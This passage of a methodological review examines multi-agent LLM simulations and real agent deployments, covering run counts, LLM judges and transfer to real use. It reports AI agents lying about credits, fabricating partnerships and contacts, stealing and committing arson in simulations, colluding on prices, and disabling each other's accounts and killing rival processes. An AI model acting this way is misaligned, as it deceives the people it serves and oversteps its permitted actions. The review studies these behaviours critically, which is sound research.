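To find deception, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions in batches of 50. It flagged 81 as deceptive. The researchers checked each one against the record of credits, votes and other actions, and confirmed 50, rejected 14 and could not verify 17. Some of the rejected cases were truthful reports of theft or arson that the model had mistaken for lies.

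The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed it had some. The 18 lies in the table exclude another 11 flags from experiments in which Claude's agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether those 11 should count.

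The count makes Claude look worse than it probably was. Its ten agents lasted 15 days, so 18 lies is 0.12 per agent per day. Grok's four lies in about four days is at least 0.10. A false claim sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and all 29 of Claude's flags came from about six episodes. Claims about credits are also easy to check, whereas half of Gemini's 16 flags concerned stories that couldn't be checked against any record.

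Akkil and colleagues argue that deception depends on the model, because Gemini agents told 10 of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed world and Claude agents told none. But in the worlds with one model each, Claude agents told 18 and Gemini agents told five. The evidence for a fixed tendency is weak because the order of the two models reverses between these settings.

It is also unclear whether lying was against the rules. The paper includes deception among the prohibited acts, but neither the prompt nor the founding constitution in its appendix bans it. Claude's agents avoided three acts that carried explicit warnings but sometimes lied in ordinary speech, which carried no warning. This fits Sehwag and colleagues' finding that giving a tool an alarming label makes models less likely to choose it.

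### The same model in different company

The mixed world led to the study's most widely repeated claim, that an agent's safety depends partly on its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*. Their evidence is the share of each model's actions that were violations:

| Model | World with one model | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
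| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Claude's 0.04% consists of three actions by one agent, Kade. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other offences in its 4,122 actions in the mixed world, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation explains the episode at least as well. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so we can't tell from the comparison how Kade would have reacted to arson there. A researcher could test this by adding a scripted arsonist to the Claude world and removing it after a week. If Kade had learned a norm, it should keep stealing after the arsonist is gone, even from agents that never harmed it.

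Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's larger, tenfold drop to the restraining influence of a low-violation majority, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the Claude pair as surrounded by a high-violation majority. Both descriptions have some basis, because two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the offences and most of the others committed few.

Grok's roles also differed between the two worlds. The 4.6% is an average over all ten roles, but in the mixed world Grok played only three: scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were central to the first fights in the Grok world. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would remove this difference. The researchers do compare one role across the worlds, but with different models. Kade's role had a violation rate of 0.07% with Claude in the mixed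 world and 3.6% with Grok in the Grok world.

Crime in the mixed world later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. The company's post dates the change to about 8 April, when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation. Mira, one of the two main offenders, had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

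This date also weakens the claim that the first week is enough to predict how a world will end. The Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds had already ended by then, but the mixed world lost most of its agents around day 11.

### One run, unequal models and an interested company

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and published one representative run of each. They report that the worlds turned out qualitatively the same but the numbers varied, so they make no statistical claims about rankings and present their observations as illustrations. Press coverage was less careful; the headline of Angelo's article in Fortune, for example, called Claude the safest.

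Repeating a simulation from identical starting conditions would give firmer results, because it would show which patterns recur. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes ten such runs of a society of 50 agents. One recurring pattern was that contact between the agents gradually narrowed to lasting pairs.

The models in Emergence World are also hard to compare. Akkil and colleagues chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to save money, and consider the four models matched in cost. But Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, not its smallest, and the Grok model was a version without reasoning. The study therefore can't separate the developers' approaches to safety from differences in ability. Running out of energy, for instance, may be mostly a failure of planning.

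Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, argues in the article that no amount of guardrails inside a model will keep such systems predictable. He proposes a separate safety layer based on *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system can't enter certain states.

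None of the five worlds had such a layer, so the study doesn't test the proposal. A check that blocked the arson tool would have prevented arson, but it would not have stopped an agent from lying about its credits. The Claude world had no crimes in 15 days, which is some evidence against the claim that training can't be enough, although one run can't refute it. To its credit, the company released its prompts and logs, and much of the criticism above relies on the paper's appendices.

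In Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), Nitta describes a second season, which began on 29 June and adds unexpected events and models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The characters and their roles stay the same, so in any mixed world it will again be hard to separate the effects of the model from those of the role unless the company rotates which model plays which role.

### Agentopia and its small copy

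Agentopia extends the time from weeks to years. In the original, 100 agents using a very large Qwen model lived in one society for ten simulated years, according to *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026). The agents plan a week at a time and have one slot a day for a solo activity, so a year involves fewer decisions than it might seem. Each agent's prompt includes its recent weekly diaries. Older diaries drop out, and the agent keeps their contents only if it has copied them to a scratchpad.

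Luo built a version small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, with five agents in an apartment and an 8-billion-parameter model. The software keeps full logs for the latest five weeks, condenses older weeks to about 200 words each, and later condenses blocks of those summaries into milestones of about 50 words. It therefore condenses each event at most twice. Two of the three runs reached the planned 52 weeks, and the third stopped in week 51 because the prompt exceeded the model's length limit.

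No agent died, but this is weak evidence of resilience. The lowest mental health score in any run was 53, far above the warning level of 20, and the same model played the agents and judged their health. A run without the layered memory also lasted 52 weeks without a death, so Luo doesn't credit the memory with keeping the agents well.

Repetition was a clearer problem, and an agent that copies its old entries can appear to have a stable personality. In early tests with fixed review questions, the agents' reflections began repeating the same wording after three to five weeks. Luo then varied the questions at random, and the problem did not recur in further short tests. In the year-long runs, however, 14% to 18% of the solo activity records that Luo checked were still exact duplicates, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and another 4% to 6% were nearly the same.

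The agents' lives also differed across the three runs. By week 40, one agent's summaries were about guilt towards his family in the first run, using writing to avoid problems in the second, and a promised visit in the third. Anyone who had seen only one run might have taken its story for the character's natural development.

### One extremist among a hundred

In Emergence World, two agents committed most of the mixed world's crimes. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of a few agents more directly, though in runs of at most five rounds. They placed 104 agents in a network, each with about six neighbours, and told some of them, the extremists, never to change their position.

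In a simulated banking crisis, agents rated from 1 to 7 how inclined they were to withdraw their savings, sell their investments and spread rumours, and how strongly they expected a collapse. The ordinary agents moved 2.79 points towards the extreme with one extremist present, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten.

This result may not show that a single agent can radicalise a hundred, because the shift was no larger with ten extremists than with one. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey from before the agents interacted, so the shift includes any effect ordinary agents had on each other by discussing a crisis for several rounds. To isolate the extremist's influence, they would need a run in which the agents talk but none is an extremist.

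The study's repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which neighbours choose to cooperate or defect, does have this control. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated in 95.4% of their choices without extremists and 83.0% with them. Part of this drop is automatic because extremists always defect. With the usual five extremists, about 30 of the 312 pairs include one. If both players in those pairs always defected and nothing else changed, cooperation would fall to about 86%. The remaining drop of about three points suggests that some mistrust spread to pairs without an extremist.

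The number of rounds also mattered. In the first round of an election scenario, ordinary agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.46 points towards the extremists, almost as far as agents on the other three models. A study that stopped there would have found all four models about equally easy to sway. By the fifth round, the Sonnet agents' shift had shrunk to 0.74 points, while agents on the other models ended between 2.72 and 2.83.

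### Which findings recur

In both Emergence World and the extremist study, models given the same instructions behaved very differently from one another, as they did in the repeated games and fisheries of earlier sections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was relatively resistant to the influence of badly behaved agents in both. This result covers only one model in two scaffolds, and other Claude models formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

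The lasting pairs in the 50-agent society may have a parallel in Emergence World's mixed population. Kade and Lovely both ran on Claude. Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls, which cited an earlier paper by Kade and made four predictions to be scored later. Mira and Flora, who both ran on Gemini, were romantic partners and committed arson together. These are only two striking cases, though, and the prompt had praised scientific discovery as the town's richest calling.

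Collapse doesn't recur. It depends heavily on the rules, because Emergence World kills agents who fail to recharge, while Luo's apartment hardly threatened anyone.

In the most consistent form of drift, agents build on their own text until it no longer matches events. Luo's agents repeated their reflections. The Gemini agents in Emergence World kept up elaborate stories that no record supported, and one claimed to have rewritten the ledger, though no tool allowed this. In the AI Village, another long-running project, a Gemini agent spent days logging another agent's "fragment counts", according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

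A builder can measure this kind of drift by having the scaffold, once a simulated day, ask each agent a few questions that the simulator can answer, such as how many credits the agent has, who is still alive and which laws have passed. Plotting the share of wrong answers over the run shows when an agent's memory begins to differ from the simulated world. The scaffold should keep the questions and answers out of the agent's memory so that the test doesn't remind the agent of the facts.

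## Deciding what the runs show

If one agent misreads a record and passes the mistake on to the other nine, a researcher who reports that ten out of ten agents got it wrong has counted one mistake ten times.

### One run, one observation

Statisticians call this error *pseudoreplication*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a network simulation. The packets share a layout and a seed, so they are a million observations of one experiment. The guide recommends finding the level at which the experimenter randomises again, summarising each unit at that level in one number and comparing those numbers. In a simulated world, that unit is usually the run.

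We can calculate how much information connected agents carry. If each agent's outcome has variance σ² and every pair of agents correlates at ρ, the average over n agents has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The factor in the second bracket is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same information. Ten agents whose outcomes correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding agents to the same run hardly helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to only about 2.0. Ten separate runs of ten agents are equivalent to about 18. In GovSim's fishery, the lake lasts either for everyone or for nobody, so the correlation for survival is 1 and the five fishermen count as one independent agent.

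The correlation ρ is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between runs rather than between agents in the same run. Estimating it takes several runs, because a single run can't show how much runs differ.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefs about a budget and had them discuss it in pairs for 30 rounds. Each copy answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. The answers of the copies that talked shifted by about 1.7 points in total across five traits, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for copies that had the briefs but no discussion.

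A further control weakens the claim in the paper's title. Copies that wrote to themselves for the same number of calls shifted by more than 1.4 points, so about three quarters of the extra shift appeared without any social contact. The remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39 in the two budget scenarios). A shift in each agent also doesn't prove that the agents became alike. The correlation between agents measures that directly, and it ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the top of that range, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one observation. That rule is safe when the correlation is unknown, but it was probably too strict for their own data.

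Researchers can still use data from inside a run if their uncertainty estimates account for observations in the same run being related. *Agent Island* has 3,601 observations of how jurors treated finalists, but five jurors in one game hear the same speeches. Murphy therefore grouped the observations by game when he calculated the margin of error.

Twenty runs on one map with one prompt provide twenty independent pieces of evidence, but only about that map and that prompt.

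### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose two models are run three times each, and every run of one survives while every run of the other collapses. If the choice of model made no difference, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to be the survivors. There are 20 ways to choose those three, and two of them give a perfect split, so the probability of such a split by chance is 2/20, which is the p-value from a two-sided *Fisher exact test*.

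| Runs of each model | Ways to choose the survivors | p for a perfect split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs in each group, even the clearest possible difference cannot reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Because of this limit, Zheng and colleagues could report only p = 0.10 in a side experiment without their memory software, and they called the result exploratory.

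In small samples, one or two exceptions can greatly weaken the evidence for a difference. In GovSim, GPT-4-turbo survived all five fishery runs and no pasture runs, which gives p = 0.008. GPT-4o survived all five fishery runs and one pasture run, which gives p = 0.048. It survived two river runs, and comparing those runs with the fishery gives p = 0.17. Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. By the usual approximation, a researcher needs about 23 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 80% and 40%.

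If an incident never occurs in 15 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 18% per run (a one-sided 95% bound). With a true rate of q, the chance of seeing no incidents in 15 runs is (1 − q)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.18. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 runs without an incident.

In Luo's small copy of Agentopia, none of the five agents died in any of three runs. If their fates were independent, that makes 15 observations without a death, and the risk per agent could be as high as 18%. If an event that killed one agent would kill them all, there are only three observations, and the risk could be as high as 63%. Under that second assumption, the risk could be as high as 95% after a single run without deaths, like the one Emergence World displayed for Claude.

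Luo compared two ten-week runs, one with a single time slot a day and one with four. Exact repetition in the agents' solo activities fell from 58% with one slot to 10% with four. But he had only one run of each kind, and the agents had different numbers of activities to record, so he doesn't claim that the extra slots made behaviour more varied.

### How far the scaffold, the prompt and the seed move a result

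In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how chance and the choice of scaffold affect results. They ran three models on 500 software repair tasks, with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because the software that runs the model introduces small differences. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

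The scaffold mattered much more. These are the average success rates at the temperatures the developers recommend:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 appears twice as good as DeepSWE-preview under the minimal scaffold, but the two perform equally well under R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it. Anyone who tested with only one scaffold would have reported either a twofold difference between the models or none.

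*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations, shows how a prompt can affect a simulation's results. The researchers repeated a published simulation of how fake news spreads, in which the original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same. On average, 56% of agents believed the news with that line and 33% without it. The researchers also paraphrased the prompts to check that the difference wasn't just sensitivity to wording. The percentages changed somewhat, but a gap of 16 points remained.

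Changing the seed doesn't always change the results much. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 short computer tasks with five seeds and found an average score of 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time and six never, so full success varied between seeds on only two tasks. Averages over many tasks are also steadier than rates based on fewer cases. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining agents, one small model's success rate was 30%, 30% and 29% over three repetitions, but it obeyed planted instructions 57%, 46% and 47% of the time.

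Long shared worlds are on the unstable side of this range. Each run gives one survival outcome for the colony, so a survival rate estimated from five runs can have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) treats variation between runs as part of the result. It compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each with a different seed, with 30 separate months of activity on Voat, a real forum. This shows whether the simulation varies as much as the real forum does, which comparing two averages would hide.

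### Separating the causes

Suppose a colony running on model B empties the algae tank while its three neighbours, running on model A, limit what they take. The cause could be the model, its scaffold, its prompt, the random seed or the neighbours it was placed with. The basic method is to change one of these, keep the rest fixed and repeat the run.

Variation between seeds is the easiest kind to handle. If both models play the same 20 seeds, the researcher can compare them seed by seed. When the two models' results on the same seed correlate at r, pairing cuts the number of runs needed to 1 − r times the number needed with separate samples, or a quarter as many at r = 0.75. The gain is probably smaller in long runs, because small differences in the agents' early choices soon produce different worlds.

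To separate a model's habits from the influence of its partners, the researcher swaps one colony's model at a time. Model B takes over one colony in a world where model A runs all four, with the same site, role and prompt. Then model A takes over one colony in a world where model B runs all four. If B overharvests both among As and among other Bs, the habit comes from the model. If it overharvests only among other Bs, the group is at least part of the cause. The swapped colony should also rotate through the sites, or the effect of a good site will look like the effect of a good model.

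It helps to keep one scripted baseline colony in every version, and to add one version without any contact and another where agents use the same number of calls to think alone. Without that last control, Zheng and colleagues might have attributed the whole shift to conversation.

Researchers should vary the wording of prompts while keeping the incentives the same. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) suggests comparing alarming scenarios with harmless counterparts. In some studies, researchers tell a model both to finish a task and to shut down, then report any wavering as resistance to shutdown. For comparison, they could tell the model to recommend one dessert and mention that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the shutdown study has measured how models handle conflicting instructions.

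Changing one thing at a time can still mislead researchers when the effect of one cause depends on another. Devstral-2 had an advantage with only one of the two scaffolds, so neither the model nor the scaffold explains it alone. To detect such interactions, researchers have to test every combination of at least the two causes they consider most likely.

These comparisons fail if something else changes unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues repeated theirs on DeepSeek, but used one model name for the runs with discussion and another for the runs without. They say they did not record the exact versions, so the difference in results may be partly due to a difference between two models.

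### When a language model judges the text

A simulator can count thefts, but finding threats and lies requires reading the agents' messages. People would need weeks to read 70,000 of them, so researchers usually give the job to another language model.

When lies are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are lies, and the judge flags 90% of the lies and 2% of the honest messages. It then flags 90 lies and 198 honest messages, so less than a third of its flags are right.

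Akkil and colleagues checked the deception flags from Emergence World and found that the judge's accuracy varied between worlds. Among the flags that could be checked against records, all were correct in the Claude world, compared with 12 of 19 in the mixed world and four of eight in the Grok world. The raw counts for the Claude and mixed worlds were almost equal, at 29 and 28. The judge also counted attempted crimes and diary entries about crimes as new crimes. It reported 414 violations in the Grok world, where the agents committed 183 crimes.

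The records also made it possible to compare what agents said with what they did. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records of all five worlds confirm only two such deals, and in one of them the recipient returned the credits. A study that relied on the messages alone would have overstated the corruption.

Checking the messages that the judge flagged can't reveal the lies it missed. People can look for those in a random sample of the other messages, but this works poorly when lies are rare. If they read 1,000 of Emergence World's unflagged actions and found no lies, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or about 200 lies, four times as many as the researchers confirmed. Researchers can work more efficiently by having the program check every statement it can verify, such as an agent's claim about its own credits, and by planting known lies in the log to see how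 many the judge finds.

Judge models can also favour models from their own family. The judge in Emergence World was a Gemini model, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore have missed some of the lies told by agents in the Gemini world.

When records can't answer a question, the comparison has to be with human judgments. The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Two raters who each flag half of the messages would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5.

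*The PIMMUR Principles* reports how six models judged whether the prompts of published simulations steered the agents too much. Their agreement with people ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 on a sample of 33 simulations. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 28% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 73%, so the choice of judge could have reversed the conclusion. The judges also tended to object to prompts that only gave an agent a personality. The human experts considered those prompts legitimate, and averaging the judges' verdicts wouldn't remove this shared error.

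A judge can also be consistent but wrong. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a judge score the same transcripts three times, and the results had a standard deviation of less than one point. That is a useful check on noise, but a judge that always mistakes sarcasm for a threat would pass it.

Even careful human raters need a definition that rules out mundane explanations. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the chess study by Palisade Research counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse the engine. The model might also just have played badly.

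### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Suppose a colony refuses to share its oxygen, and its reasoning says that a storm is coming. It is tempting to accept this as the cause, but the text and the act can come apart. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers slipped a model a hint about the answer to a question. The hint often changed the answer, but the model's written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases. (Another passage in their paper turns this round and gives 20% to 30% as the share of cases without a mention.)

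Some researchers have read such omissions as attempts to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often a model leaves out a real influence for innocent reasons, so there is no baseline for calling the omissions suspicious. The same caution applies to incriminating text, since a model that writes about betraying its neighbours may be considering a possibility it then rejects, or playing the role its prompt describes.

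A better test is to change the supposed reason. The researcher restores the simulator to the moment before the refusal and lets the colony decide again, perhaps 20 times with the storm in the forecast and 20 times without it. If the colony refuses equally often either way, the storm was not the reason, even if the colony wrote that it was. Researchers can also score reasoning and action separately. *SchemeArena* (2026) does this to find out whether harmful plans lead to harmful acts, and whether such acts occur without a written plan.

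An agent's reasoning is still useful for finding hypotheses and locating the step where a run went wrong. It becomes misleading when a paper quotes one memorable passage without counting how often such passages occur. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with the ape-language research of the 1970s, which relied on anecdotes such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

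### What a report must contain

A reader can trust a claim about a model's behaviour only if the report includes:

- the exact model versions and settings, with the full prompts, tools, scaffold and simulator code
- the number of runs under each condition, what varied between them, and the result of every run, including those that crashed or that the team excluded because of an exploit
- the main measure and comparison, with a statement of whether the team chose them before seeing the results
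- a margin of error based on runs, and an upper bound wherever the count is zero
- results for baseline agents and, if the claim is about social influence, for agents without partners
- results under at least one rewording of the prompt and, if the claim ranks models, under a second scaffold and with different partners
- for anything a language model judged, its instructions, its agreement with people, the share of flags that the records confirmed and an estimate of what it missed
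- complete logs, so that readers can see how typical the quoted passages are

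## Judging what carries over to real deployments

A report can contain all of this and still describe nothing but a simulated world. *Transfer* is the degree to which behaviour seen in a simulator also appears in real use. How much transfer a reader has to take on trust depends on the claim. Four claims are common, each harder to support than the one before it:

- *Possibility*: an agent can behave this way. One logged case is enough, as long as the agent chose the action and the scaffold did not fill it in.
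- *Recurrence*: agents keep behaving this way under stated conditions. The evidence is a series of independent runs, including some with other seeds and other wording.
- *Comparison*: one model behaves this way more than another. Both models have to face the same conditions, and their order should hold under a second scaffold and with different partners.
- *Rate*: the behaviour will occur in a given share of real uses. Simulated runs can't establish this alone, because the rate also depends on how often real users put an agent in the situation.

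If s is a kind of situation and b is the behaviour, the rate is

P(b) = Σₛ P(s) × P(b | s)

A simulator can estimate P(b | s), the chance of a behaviour in a situation that the designer built. Estimating P(s), how often that situation arises, requires records of real use. Suppose agents with conflicting orders lock each other out of a shared computer in 60% of runs. Lockouts will then occur in 0.6% of real jobs if one job in 100 involves conflicting orders, but in only 0.006% if one in 10,000 does. The behaviour's overall rate is the sum of P(b | s) × P(s) over all situations, including those that no designer thought of, for which simulated runs provide no estimate.

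### The vending business, simulated and real

The closest thing to a direct comparison between simulation and deployment involves vending businesses. Andon Labs tested models on a simulated one, then worked with Anthropic to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real one for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the company's chat system. The shop was still partly simulated, because Claudius's email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling it.

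Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it asked customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

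Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the business did much better and that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business had branches in New York and London. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

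A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it granted Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

We can't credit the recovery to the newer models, because the tools, the instructions and the number of branches changed in the same months. Customers also got tired of pressing for deals. In a simulator, Anthropic could have rerun the old model with the new tools and the original customers.

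Some of the remaining failures came from situations that only real people would think of. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job of chief executive.

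Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Bloomberg reported one of Luna's mistakes in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Between 4 March and 22 June, the shop took $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on its language models, according to *Vending-Bench*, a talk by Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders. These figures exclude rent.

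Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm that spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested using an oven, where they would probably have exploded.

Andon Labs then put GPT-5.5 in charge, and the results improved. But Gemini had run the café while newspaper coverage was bringing in unusual demand, so the accounts don't support a comparison between the models, as Petersson warns. GPT-5.5 also misread the evidence when it concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them.

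| Failure | In the simulated business | In the real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the wrong people | GPT-5.1 paid a supplier too early | Claudius gave discounts on request; Gemini accepted a customer's claim to a 99% discount |
| Stating things that were false | Claude models quoted supplier prices they had made up | Claudius made up a payment account |
| Withholding refunds | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 | Not reported; the chief executive agent refunded too freely |
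| Fixing prices | Several Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported; Claudius had no rival agents to collude with |
| Overlooking physical facts | Hardly possible, since goods are entries in a program | Eggs without a stove |

Misplaced trust and invented facts appear in both settings and in more than one model, which is decent evidence that they recur. With refunds, Claude erred in opposite directions, keeping customers' money in simulation but giving too much away in the office.

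The difference in models may explain this, since Claudius ran on Sonnet versions older than the Opus models that withheld refunds. The customers may matter just as much. In Vending-Bench a program calculates purchases, so no buyer haggles for a discount. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius act like a friend who wants to be nice. This trait would show only when somebody asks for a favour. To settle the question, Andon Labs would have to run the same model version in both settings during the same weeks.

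The agreement between simulation and shop is also weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because Andon Labs used lessons from real deployments when it built Vending-Bench 2. We should expect a simulator modelled on the shops to produce some of the same failures. To test transfer, researchers have to make predictions from the simulation before the shop opens.

### Agents on the live internet

AI Digest's long-running AI Village gives agents running on different models their own computers, email accounts and full internet access, along with a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals between April and December 2025. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity with help from people in the chat. Later, largely on their own, they made about $200 selling merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment, but mistakenly left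 out a control condition.

Their failures reached real people too. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, most of which contained made-up claims about partnerships or users. Only a few dozen arrived, because the other addresses did not exist. OpenAI's o3 also invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed the list was real, and together they wasted more than eight hours on it.

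That episode closely resembles the one in Emergence World, where agents spent days preparing to welcome a resident who did not exist. In both settings, one false statement entered the shared record and the agents agreed with each other instead of checking it. This may be the best example of transfer so far, because the failure comes from how agents interact and doesn't depend on how realistic the simulated customers are.

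Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, which means they show only that such behavior is possible. The project has only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded its own misclicks as computer faults and came to expect more of them. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have done the same.

A few findings have stronger evidence. For example, in a contest to play as many games as possible, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied their choices. When the team repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it had found.

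The team also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for planned deception. In 64 cases, an agent wrote that it would fabricate something and then did so. That rate, about one in 1,700, is a lower bound on false claims because the agents also made many without stating any intention. It also depends on the goals the team chose, so ordinary users shouldn't expect the same rate.

### From an incident to an experiment

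An incident in real use shows that something can happen, and researchers can then recreate the situation and repeat it. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic describes doing this with a conflict between agents. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none had any information about the others.

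Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing competing processes. Each model was run in 120 episodes. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end within the four hours. These results support the claim that such conflicts recur, and they allow a comparison among Claude models on this task. They can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts happen in deployment, because Anthropic doesn't report how often users give agents conflicting orders.

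Anthropic also expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents on the same model chose the same name for their code branch. A simulated world of identical agents may therefore exaggerate failures in which all the agents make the same bad choice at once.

The same post includes a test relevant to the shopkeeping agents that were easily fooled. An agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and because the reports overlap, its lies eventually contradict what the honest scouts say. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. This suggests that newer models would be harder to fool in a shop, but only when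 other evidence contradicts the lie. Claudius had no such evidence when it heard a plausible story about the vote for chief executive.

Andon Labs has tried to recreate a real incident in simulation. The company also runs radio stations with AI presenters, and one presenter, running on Gemini, played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis. To find out how often this would happen, the company copied the agent's accumulated history and surroundings, then ran the simulation from there. Petersson reports 25 trials for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

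With no cases in 25 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. All the trials also concern the same request, "Erika", so they don't show how these models respond to offensive requests in general. Replaying many requests from many stations would fix that. No published study seems to have taken the next step of predicting a rate from simulated runs and then counting the behaviour in deployment records.

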